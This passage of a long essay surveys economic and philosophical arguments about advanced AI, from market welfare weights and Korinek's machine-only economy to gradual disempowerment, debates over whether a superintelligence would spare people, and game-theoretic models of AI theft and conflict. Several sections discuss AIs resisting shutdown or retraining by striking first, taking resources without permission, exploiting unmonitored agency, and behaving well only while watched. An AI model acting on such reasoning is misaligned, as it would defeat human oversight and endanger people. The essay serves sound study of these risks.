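|---|---|---|---|
| First household | 90 | 90% | 9% |
| Second household | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Third household | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Machine buyers | 900 | – | 90% |

The third household has no weight, so the weighted sum would stay the same even if the household lost its only source of water. This is a limiting case, because Negishi assumes that everyone has at least some income. As a household's wealth falls from 10 to 1 to 0.01, its weight falls with it. Nobody in the example wishes the household harm. A neighbour might well feel sorry for it and buy it food, but its hunger would then affect the market through the neighbour's money.

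When the machines arrive, each household's weight falls by nine tenths, although none of them has lost any money. Whether they are worse off depends on what the machines buy. If the machines make their own steel and buy it from one another, the households might not notice, or might enjoy cheaper steel. But the supply of land is fixed, so if every buyer spends the same fraction of its wealth on land, the first household's share of the land falls from 90 to 9 per cent. For a machine, "utility" need only mean that its purchases follow a consistent pattern, and the calculation is the same whether or not anyone enjoys the result.

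DeLong lists the conditions for all this, including good information, no firm with the power to set prices, and no side effects such as pollution. Real markets break all of them to some extent, and real governments tax some people and support others. Negishi's sum also describes where trading ends up, not whether a market can literally have a goal. But it shows how a system could treat a person as worthless without any judgement that they are.

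Some economists have put the weights into software on purpose. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) examines the computer models economists use to compare climate policies. If such a model simply maximised human welfare, its solution would make incomes more equal across the world's regions. Negishi weights prevent this by freezing the current distribution of income, and Stanton thought hardly any of the models' users knew they were there. Equitable Growth objects that a good government should count everyone's utility equally even if it can't redistribute income. An AI that learned to plan by reproducing what markets do might pick up the market's weights without anyone noticing.

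### Korinek's machine-only economy

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), by the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, presents a model in which machines are buyers in their own right. In the model, people and machines both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. Ordinary economics counts a worker's lunch as consumption and a server's electricity as a business cost, but Korinek's model treats both as resources an agent absorbs to maintain itself. He points out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness.

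In his simplest version, total output is

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

T is the amount of resources in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, and Aₕ and Aₘ are how productive each kind is. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the fixed resources matter. People and machines are interchangeable here except in how much they get done. Each population needs a certain amount of output as upkeep and shrinks if it gets less.

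People are better off without machines until a machine can produce more than its own upkeep, after which they gain from having some. People do best when they own all the land and the machines receive only their upkeep. At the other extreme, the machines own everything and produce only for other machines, and the economy works perfectly well. "Humans won't be needed for it to function," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches. He calls it a fallacy that humans are necessary to provide demand.

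Suppose a machine does ten times as much work as a person and costs the same to keep. Owners will keep adding machines until one more would earn only enough to cover its upkeep. At that point a person's wage, for a tenth of the work, would be a tenth of what they need to live on. People might still be rich in such an economy, but only if they owned land or machines.

Korinek concludes that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population will both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: people keep all the property, machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume, or human labour remains essential for something machines can't do without. It's hard to believe that machines would have no use for land or energy. Human labour is essential now, but an AI that can do everything people do would change that.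 In the long run, then, avoiding this outcome depends almost entirely on people keeping the property.

Korinek suggests several ways for machines to get some of it. They might save more patiently than people, use force, or take resources without permission, as computer viruses already do. A very intelligent machine might also collect what he calls agency rents, the extra income an agent can keep because its owner can't check everything it does. He puts these possibilities into the model as assumptions, and the model doesn't estimate how likely they are. It does show that an economy with no human customers is coherent, which many people find hard to believe at first.

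### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any sudden takeover, and without any AI setting out to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly give people things they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
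2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AIs may be better than people at collecting those rewards.
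5. Problems in one system make the others worse, as when a company uses its profits to change the law and then earns more because of the change.
6. If several systems drift away from what people want at the same time, people may become unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas make the coffee available, mostly out of self-interest, and the buyer can pay mainly because he or she also does useful work for someone. The economy seems helpful to people because they are on both sides of nearly every transaction, which would no longer be true if AI did the work.

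They cite two American figures as evidence that people still drive the economy. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. The 60 per cent figure includes part of what self-employed people earn, and a measure that counts only employees' pay and benefits is lower. In 2018, Korinek thought that labour's share was already declining, and listed this among the developments that would fit a rise of intelligent machines. But such a decline can have many causes besides AI.

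The figures for spending differ too. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) puts human consumption at 68 per cent of GDP in 2018, investment in machines at 18 per cent and government at 17 per cent. (These add up to more than 100 because the country imported more than it exported.) Binder's 2026 article puts consumption higher, at about four fifths of output, probably because he includes schools and other things that governments provide. Korinek thinks the official accounts greatly understate what machines absorb, since firms record most of it as a running cost, but "investment" also includes new houses, which people live in. In the long run, consumption's share is probably a better figure to watch than labour's. Labour's share could fall a long way while people lived comfortably from stocks and pensions, but a large fall in consumption's share would mean that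 the economy was producing more and more for somebody or something else.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people have plenty of money and might live better than today, but they control a shrinking part of a fast-growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop maintaining things that only people use. Some goods might stay very cheap even then, so a person might have endless free entertainment but be unable to afford a home.

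Ten years of rising wages would fit the pessimistic story about as well as the optimistic one. In their simple model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Binder likewise thinks human workers might crowd into factories during the investment boom that follows the arrival of such AI.

People seem to have gained much of their influence by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that expanded schooling and political rights when they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Binder adds that rulers who live off oil revenue can ignore their people, and often do. But good institutions seem able to preserve people's influence for some time after they are no longer needed. Norway found a great deal of oil and remained a democracy with a generous welfare state. Many countries also spend heavily on pensioners who no longer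 work, although pensioners vote and the people who pay for them expect to be old one day. Nobody has yet tested whether institutions can preserve people's influence when almost no one is needed.

### Customers, owners and laws

Alexander raised some of the best objections to the ascended economy himself. He pointed out that the first companies must have sold things to people, the next ones sold things to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve some human want, at least indirectly. A loop of steel and robots serves none, so he saw no clear reason for anyone to pay to start one, and thought it could only happen by accident. An early commenter added that even if AI made nearly everyone's work worthless, the owners of the AIs would still have enormous fortunes to spend.

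Alexander answered that accidents might add up. Suppose a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a human customer, each serving the layer below it slightly wrongly. If 99 per cent of what the customer wanted survived each step, only about 37 per cent would survive all hundred. His real examples include traders who considered building floating platforms halfway between New York and London to trade a fraction of a second faster, and two pricing programs that reacted to each other and pushed a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Neither is much like a self-sustaining economy. Nobody paid $20 million for the book, and markets often end such behaviour because the people responsible lose money. An industry that produces only for itself usually turns out to be a bubble. Like the 9-tonne loop, it keeps going only while outsiders put money in, whereas a 12-tonne loop could keep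 going without them.

Somebody might also build one deliberately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models today's economy as investing a fraction of GDP in an automated sector each year, while that sector reinvests everything it makes. The fraction affects how soon the automated sector dominates, but not how fast it eventually grows, so a fairly small group of investors could be enough. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued about whether anyone would want this. One asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another compared people to native animals on a planet where someone is building automated factories, which can double in number whether or not the animals want the products. The first reader replied that this assumed humans had lost control. The other suggested that people in control might still run an arms race, which has no natural limit. The first reader didn't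 see that as a normal continuation of today's economy, but an arms race may be the most plausible reason for an economy to grow far beyond what people want to consume. Some people would then still be steering the economy, at least for a while, even if most people no longer counted.

The objection about owners is harder to answer. Alexander suspected that humans would always be "stockholders of last resort", because however many funds own other funds, the chain has to end with a person. He allowed that someone might set up an automated charity with the fixed goal of supporting mathematics, but he thought that if it held 0.1 per cent of the money, it would have only 0.1 per cent of the influence.

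But shares of wealth don't stay fixed. Binder estimates that an automated economy doubles in about 12 months if it reinvests everything and in about 20 months if it reinvests half. Suppose the charity reinvests everything while people spend half of what their machines produce. Starting with 0.1 per cent of the wealth, the charity would overtake all the people together after about 25 years. Nothing could grow that fast for so long, since the charity would have to become some thirty million times its original size. At more familiar rates of 5 per cent a year for the charity and 3 per cent for people, it would take about 360 years, and people would have had the benefit of their spending all along. Still, owning nearly everything at the start won't keep people in charge for ever if some owners never spend.

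Owning shares also gives people less control than it seems to. Alexander imagines a company that would do something terrible to raise its share price, even if it killed many of its shareholders, because its goal is to maximise shareholder value rather than keep them alive. This case is extreme and assumes that nobody gave the company a better goal. Korinek's agency rents are a more ordinary version of the same problem.

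Governments could give people more wealth. If a government took 100 of the machine buyers' 900 and gave it to the third household in the table, that household's weight would rise from 0 to 10 per cent, ten times the second household's. Alexander suggests giving every citizen a few shares in the ascended economy, and thinks the result would be really good, at least temporarily. Korinek's proposals include a guaranteed subsistence income and a reserve of property that only humans may own. The cost could be small compared with what such an economy would produce. Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone on Earth could be given the living standard of a wealthy American.

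Whether governments would do it is a political question, and the pessimists mostly doubt that they would keep doing it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to represent its citizens. Binder points out that a country that held back its robots could soon face a neighbour with a much larger industry and army. This gives people a good reason to settle questions of ownership early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Rights won then might not last, but defending them would be far easier than winning them later.

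Alexander also doubts that laws would hold back companies much cleverer than the people writing them. Companies already look for loopholes, and sometimes take over the bodies that regulate them. He describes a ride-hailing app with no owner, which takes payment in Bitcoin and pays anyone who will lend it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it couldn't shut the app down without arresting the drivers and passengers. Escaping the law this way would be much harder for a steelworks or a mine, because a government can easily find it and cut off its electricity. As Arbel and colleagues argue, having to pay damages can also influence a firm that doesn't care about the law. Alexander's most hopeful suggestion is that very intelligent companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth, though he wasn't sure it would also protect people.

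If every shareholder and voter also had a very capable AI adviser that was loyal to them, it could warn them that they were losing control and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough. A company that stops to consult its human owners may lose business to one that doesn't, however honest its AI is, and the owners may well tell the AI not to ask. So good advisers would make the loss of control easier to see, but stopping it would still take an agreement between competitors, and between countries.

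Alexander wrote, "I don't think the future will be like this". He thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around AI. The ascended economy was his guess about what would happen if AI reached human level without suddenly leaping beyond it, and the economy then grew very fast. He thought the first couple of years might not be so bad, and that people would at least be able to see the danger coming.

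## The view that it would care about people at least a little

People might survive in an economy that no longer needed them if the AI systems running it cared about them slightly. Paul Christiano, an American AI alignment researcher, argued in a long online exchange with Soares and Yudkowsky in 2023 that this was fairly plausible. He was disputing only the claim that an AI would care so little about people either way that it would use them for their atoms. He still gave an AI takeover about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and thought it would probably be an irreversible mistake even if it didn't.

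Christiano calls an agent "kind", for want of a better word, if it gives some weight to what existing weak creatures want. He measures its kindness by the share of its resources it would use for them. An agent with a kindness of one in a trillion would go to a little trouble for people when that took almost none of its resources, but it wouldn't make any real sacrifice for them.

### Why a mind might be slightly kind

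Christiano's main evidence is human kindness toward weaker creatures. Most people care a little about whether cows get what they want, and wouldn't kill them for a trivial gain. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed. An AI that spent less than a trillionth of its resources this way would be a million times less kind, and he finds it strange that anyone is confident of such a large difference.

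Humans are only one example, which is weak evidence about AI, especially when humans choose which of their own traits to consider. Someone who argued that AI will like art because humans do would be generalizing from a human quirk. Christiano thinks kindness is different, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, however kind or unkind that species was.

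He also argues from the untidiness of minds. Suppose an AI ends up with *N* separate preferences, and each has a small chance *p* of being a kind one. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each preference has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63 per cent with a thousand preferences and 95 per cent with three thousand. Each preference might control only a tiny part of the AI's resources, but Christiano's argument requires only a tiny part. The calculation assumes that the preferences arise independently. If one training process produced them all, and that process had no tendency to produce kindness, three thousand preferences might be hardly more likely to include a kind one than a single preference would be to be kind.

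Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a combination of accidents. People had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, and understood one another partly through empathy. Evolution also changed them little after they became clever enough to manage without kind habits. He expects something like kindness to be much rarer in AIs than in evolved creatures, and practically absent from AIs trained by today's methods. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same accidents. He argues that if ten unrelated things each made people a bit kinder, other minds probably have their own accidents that produce some kindness. AIs learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for being kind to users, or at least for seeming so.

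Farming makes the human example look less reassuring. One reader of the exchange pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. People's slight kindness hasn't saved chickens, because people want the meat much more than they want the chickens to be happy. Christiano's case therefore depends on an AI having to give up very little to spare people.

### The price of leaving people alive

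The sun's light spreads out over a sphere, and the Earth blocks a small disc of it. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the sun, the share of the light that reaches us is

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)²

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI would lose only that fraction of the sun's energy by leaving a gap for us in Soares's shell of collectors.

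An AI could keep people alive on much less energy than the Earth gets from the sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the sun's output, though growing food would multiply the energy needed. A trillionth of the sun's output would be about twenty times all the energy humanity uses now, but less than a four-hundredth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. So an AI that had only one sun, and cared just enough to give people a trillionth of its output, might keep everyone in well-supplied shelters and still take the light from the oceans and forests.

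An AI that meant to spread to other stars would have the resources of far more than one sun, so sparing people might mainly delay it. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the Earth, so an AI that kept the planet habitable would have to expand a little more slowly. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that sparing people would reduce the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth in total. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave similar figures in autumn 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thought that keeping people alive on Earth would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's resources, and that scanning their brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth.

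When the gain from killing people is so small, a system that gives their deaths even slight weight may pass it up. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each person it kills as −1, a star that people get to use as +10, and a star it uses itself as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would leave us alive. But it would never give us a star of our own, because it would lose 990 points each time. The reader thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance that training would lead to an AI sparing people for a reason like this.

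Greenblatt is much more hopeful. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at about 20 per cent, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that it exists and works. The 85 per cent isn't an estimate of kindness alone, because it includes AIs that spare people in return for some reward from others. He then adds up the ways people might die if misaligned AIs took over:

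| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | About a 25% chance that a large share of people die, extinction included |
| AIs that want to kill people, or change them beyond recognition | 4% | About an 8% chance that many die, extinction included |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average |

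Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, and on average about half of everyone now alive would die. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the exact numbers matter less than the breakdown. Very slight kindness helps mainly against the first cause, where people die as a by-product of something else. It would do little to restrain an AI that could greatly improve its chances of taking over by killing a billion people.

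Competition could also mean that an AI has to give up more to help people. If many AIs are racing to build industry and can't agree on limits, one that slows down for people might lose a substantial share of its resources to the others. Greenblatt also mentions a more mundane problem, that organisations hardly ever do a good job of tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. Christiano accepts that if developers train an AI for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious handicap, it will eventually stop being kind. Competition between agents could have the same effect without anyone intending it. A network of copies that already controlled everything would be under much less pressure, so a small preference for helping people would have a better chance of lasting.

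### A narrow target

Yudkowsky objects that an AI wouldn't leave the Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do without it. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he would hardly miss it. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

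Yudkowsky was answering people who expect superintelligences to leave us alone because the solar system is so big, and his answer seems right. It works less well against Christiano, who already assumes that the AI cares slightly about people. To answer him, Yudkowsky would need to add that an AI is no more likely to care about people than to have any other possible preference. That is hard to believe of an AI that learns from human writing and spends its training working for people.

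In another reply, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book, Soares and Yudkowsky suppose that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They still expect this to go badly, because the AI's other preferences would interfere. People who want to preserve nature would probably do something about parasites that eat animals alive if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to edit them first.

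Caring about people a little could also take many forms. An AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so humanity would die the first time someone wished for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They think only a few of the many ways of caring slightly about humanity would lead to a future people would like.

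They also deny that an AI with most of our values would give us most of what we value. An AI that shared all of them except our liking for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They accept that an AI could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean, so they don't conclude that developers would have to write down every human value perfectly. But they doubt that present training methods could reliably produce such an AI. They mostly expect that AIs won't pick up preferences from the ideas they read about, which they suspect is a human habit connected with peer pressure and tribal life.

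### Asking people what they want

Christiano thinks Soares makes helping sound much harder than it is. When ordinary people try to help someone who turns out to hate the help, they try something else. He imagines weak but intelligent aliens wondering whether humans would murder them. One alien says humans have nothing to gain by it and seem to care a bit about being nice. Another expects humans to have such strong opinions about alien society that their help would be as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the second alien has misunderstood how caring normally works. A slightly kind AI could find out that people don't want to die without a theory of what they would want after ideal reflection.

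Soares answered that people can come to harm without ever refusing anything. They might welcome each step of a long change and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He said many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if someone gave them the power. Another participant replied that anyone worried about ruining the aliens could leave them alone. During the exchange, Soares came to take somewhat more seriously the possibility that an AI with more or less random drives would keep existing people and warp them, and he thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000.

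Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that this sort of kindness would survive much reflection. An AI that thought hard about whom to be kind to might see no reason to favour the people who happen to exist over more appealing ones it could create. He thinks he would probably reach a similar view himself. Christiano doesn't believe that people would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures, given enough time to think. Someone else argued that even a roughly kind AI would try to steer its reflection towards something recognisably kind. That is plausible if the AI can foresee where its reflection will lead, which people often can't.

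Much of the remaining disagreement is about how training goes wrong. If training gives an AI a distorted version of what its developers wanted, that version will probably still involve people in some way. But the AI might instead have goals unrelated to anything the developers wanted, and behave well only because it knew they were watching. There would then be little reason to expect it to care about people even one part in a trillion. The two sides also disagree about whether respect for others' wishes is a fairly simple thing that many kinds of mind might have, or a mixture peculiar to humans.

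Christiano seems to have the stronger case about survival. Sparing people who don't want to die is a much easier target than giving them a wonderful future, and most of the examples used to show that the target is narrow describe people who are alive but living badly. Slight concern could still make things worse. One reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted. He was disputing only the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

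### Being nice to someone and liking happy people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to define niceness more precisely. He compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with a utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible. Given enough power, both would have a reason to take human bodies apart, the AI to make paperclips and the utilitarian to make some material that produced pleasure more efficiently. Pleasure is a more human goal than paperclips, but pursuing it this way would still kill people.

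Carlsmith thinks that a nice agent responds directly to the preferences of those it deals with. If some aliens don't want to be killed, that is itself a reason not to kill them, even if the agent would rather use their atoms for something else. Other reasons can count too, and Carlsmith rejects the view that morality is just satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists. But whether a system cares about people's wishes matters in practice. A system that cared only about their welfare might replace them with something that fared better, but if it also cared about their wishes, their refusal would count against doing so.

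An AI could be nice in this sense and still have very odd tastes. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on boxes of paperclips and stack them in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Similarly, people could live safely beside an AI with strange goals if it respected what was theirs. This may be easier to achieve than an AI that shares our values. A market of agents could partly achieve it by enforcing property rights, but this would do little for people who owned nothing.

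Carlsmith doesn't claim that AIs will be nice, or that many kinds of agent would become nice. Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, thinks niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. Respecting boundaries also requires someone to decide where they are, and people have argued for centuries about property and taxation.

### What the ants could have asked for

Consulting people is most useful when they understand the choices. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers what happens when they don't. He asks whether we could give a superintelligence sensible instructions, setting aside whether it would want to follow them. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could imagine, so he writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans who serve ants according to the ants' own ideas.

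In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, as ants might want. They never study disease, so they can do nothing when the ants start dying. In the second, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and spear them. Some ants die in the process. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they can't conceive of an anteater farm.

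In the next three memoirs, the humans have knowledge but can use it only in limited ways. In one, they identify a fungus that is killing the ants but still do only the tasks they always did. In another, they may only give advice, which ants can't understand when it's about infection. In the other, they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, such as turning a sick ant away from the nest, which rules out an antifungal drug. In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged, and they turn whole planets into laboratories for its defence. In the last, a council works out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

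Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood relativity would be very different creatures. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what was good for them.

People aren't in quite the same position as ants, because they can refuse, ask questions and learn. Conitzer allows that people could still contribute usefully to decisions if AI became only somewhat cleverer than them, but he isn't confident that it would stop there. His example weakens hopes of a good future more than hopes of survival, because "don't kill us" is a request humans can easily understand and express. But if he is right, even a kind superintelligence would have to make many choices about people using its own judgement.

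### Whether intelligence leads to moral concern

Some writers expect that judgement to be good, because they think a very intelligent being would discover what is right and act on it. This is a different claim from Christiano's. On their view, concern for people would come from understanding morality and might be strong, while his slight kindness would be left over from training. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, as its title suggests, starts from moral realism, the view that there are true moral facts. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* sets out the argument in steps:

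1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Intelligence tends to bring true beliefs.
3. It therefore tends to bring true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a very good reason not to do it.

If this argument is right, superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral. Its fourth step is the most doubtful. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But he held that its designers would determine its original motivations.

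Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, gives a more cautious version. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem reach the same result. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and AIs will come to agree about them. She doesn't claim certainty, because nobody knows for sure what the moral truths are or how to discover them. She also says that free agents can recognise a duty and still choose not to carry it out.

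Sekatskaya adds that some moral rules might spread among intelligent beings even if moral realism is false. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. But an AI that could rewrite itself might drop such a rule once it no longer needed people. She replies with a thought experiment about a "psychopathy pill", which would stop people caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because they care about babies now. An AI that identified with its concern for people might refuse to delete that concern for the same reason. She thinks this would happen only if people stopped controlling AIs by force and gave them rights.

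The pill example helps explain why an AI's concern for people might last, but not how the AI would come to have it. An AI that cared only about paperclips could refuse a "conscience pill" on the same grounds. So the example doesn't support the idea that intelligence itself leads to concern for people.

The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes the most direct objection, which is that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at saying what anyone ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without wanting to do what it ought. Other philosophers have argued that moral learning and general intelligence depend on each other, and that a being able to reconsider its goals would see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't mean having a motive to change it. People sometimes revise their deepest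 goals, but he thinks AIs may be different because developers can train them to pursue almost any reward. He leaves open whether developers will still be able to do this with an AI that can solve a very wide range of real problems.

Moral internalism seems to offer a way round this objection. Its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. A superintelligence that knew the moral truth would then be motivated to follow it. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

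Dung thinks the argument fails even if both views are true. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't really made a moral judgement, but it would still have killed everyone.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models pick up human values as they learn to imitate human arguments, so they learn knowledge and values together. A language model planning a paperclip factory would draw on what people have written about factories, and hardly any of that writing would suggest turning living tissue into paperclips, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's example. This is a fair description of a model that continues a human line of reasoning, but it is less convincing for an agent that has since learned from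 rewards to reach a target by any effective means. The argument also supports Christiano more than the idea of moral convergence, because the model's concern for people would come from human writing, and a model could be just as intelligent without that concern.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. Van Belle has little confidence that more sentient beings would be more moral, and mentions the saying that power corrupts. He is more confident that superintelligences would vary more than people do, so the worst might be more malicious than we can imagine. He is also fairly confident that they would put their own needs first. His confidence ratings are subjective, and he says no empirical evidence supports the list.

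Even a superintelligence that did what was right might not be good for people. If pleasure is all that matters morally, it might replace us with the more efficient material Carlsmith describes. Conitzer asks whether we would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards if that turned out to be right. Sekatskaya accepts that an AI that knew the moral truth would have a duty to disobey people whose demands conflicted with that truth.

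## The view that it would have practical reasons to deal with people

Even an AI with no kindness or moral motives would have to decide what to do about eight billion people who own things, make things and can cause trouble. It might deal with them because it would benefit. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) tries to work out when it would. He assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants resources, such as the zinc it needs to make paperclips, which people own. His four models differ in what people can do if the AI takes the zinc without paying.

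### An AI that people can still punish

In the first model, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can accept the loss, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. Punishing the AI has drawbacks for people too. The payoffs below are made up, but they follow the order Thompson assumes.

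| What happens | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 4 | 5 |
| The AI steals it and people do nothing | 10 | −6 |
| The AI steals it and people punish the theft | −3 | −2 if punishing is cheap, −9 if it is dear |

If people would lose only 2 by punishing a theft, they will punish it, because they lose 6 if they let it go. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, since 4 is better than −3. If punishing would leave people with a loss of more than 6, they will let the theft go. The AI foresees that too, so it steals and gets 10. Its own payoffs are the same in both cases, and it buys the zinc in the first only because people would lose less by punishing it than by letting it steal.

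It follows that people will tolerate thefts that cost them less than punishing the thief would. Thompson accepts this and compares it to the way societies tolerate some crime. A network that deals with millions of people could take a little from each, and nobody would find it worth going to court. But the model includes only one theft. A government that expected a million small thefts might punish the first few at a loss to deter the rest.

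A network of copies can easily do without one, so the punishment would also have to affect the whole network, for instance by limiting its computing power.

Thompson's AI buys the zinc because it expects to benefit. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law a misaligned AI could not expect to benefit from such a deal. A company owns its AI and all of the AI's time and earnings. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, a replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent is worth much more to the company, so it will want to shut down or retrain the first one. The threat of punishment does little to deter an AI that expects to be shut down anyway.

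Salib and Goldstein think this leaves people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the opponent with 0. If people stay peaceful, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

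Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People could then trade computing power for, say, a cancer cure, and both sides would gain from each of many such deals. If future trade added 5 to the value of peace for each side, peace would be worth 8, and striking a peaceful partner would be worth only 4. In this illustration, though, a side that expected an attack would still do better to strike first, so trade can keep the peace only if each side believes that the other wants peace.

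Ordinary courts can enforce small deals between people and AIs, and neither side has to risk very much on any one deal. A contract not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that, as AIs became more capable, people could credibly promise to keep a law against shutting them down, and such a law would help the AIs only at people's expense.

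The model treats people as one player and AIs as another. This is quite realistic for a network of copies, because copies that share a goal and can coordinate would act much like a single decision-maker. It is less realistic for people, because the company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, but the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to take the company's side. So the people with the most power to start a conflict may have too little reason to avoid one.

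Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which could do people great harm but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. They think this category may cover a very wide range of abilities. An AI that could reliably defeat humanity might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Thompson's other three models are about AIs that people can't punish at all.

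### Competing rulers and a single ruler

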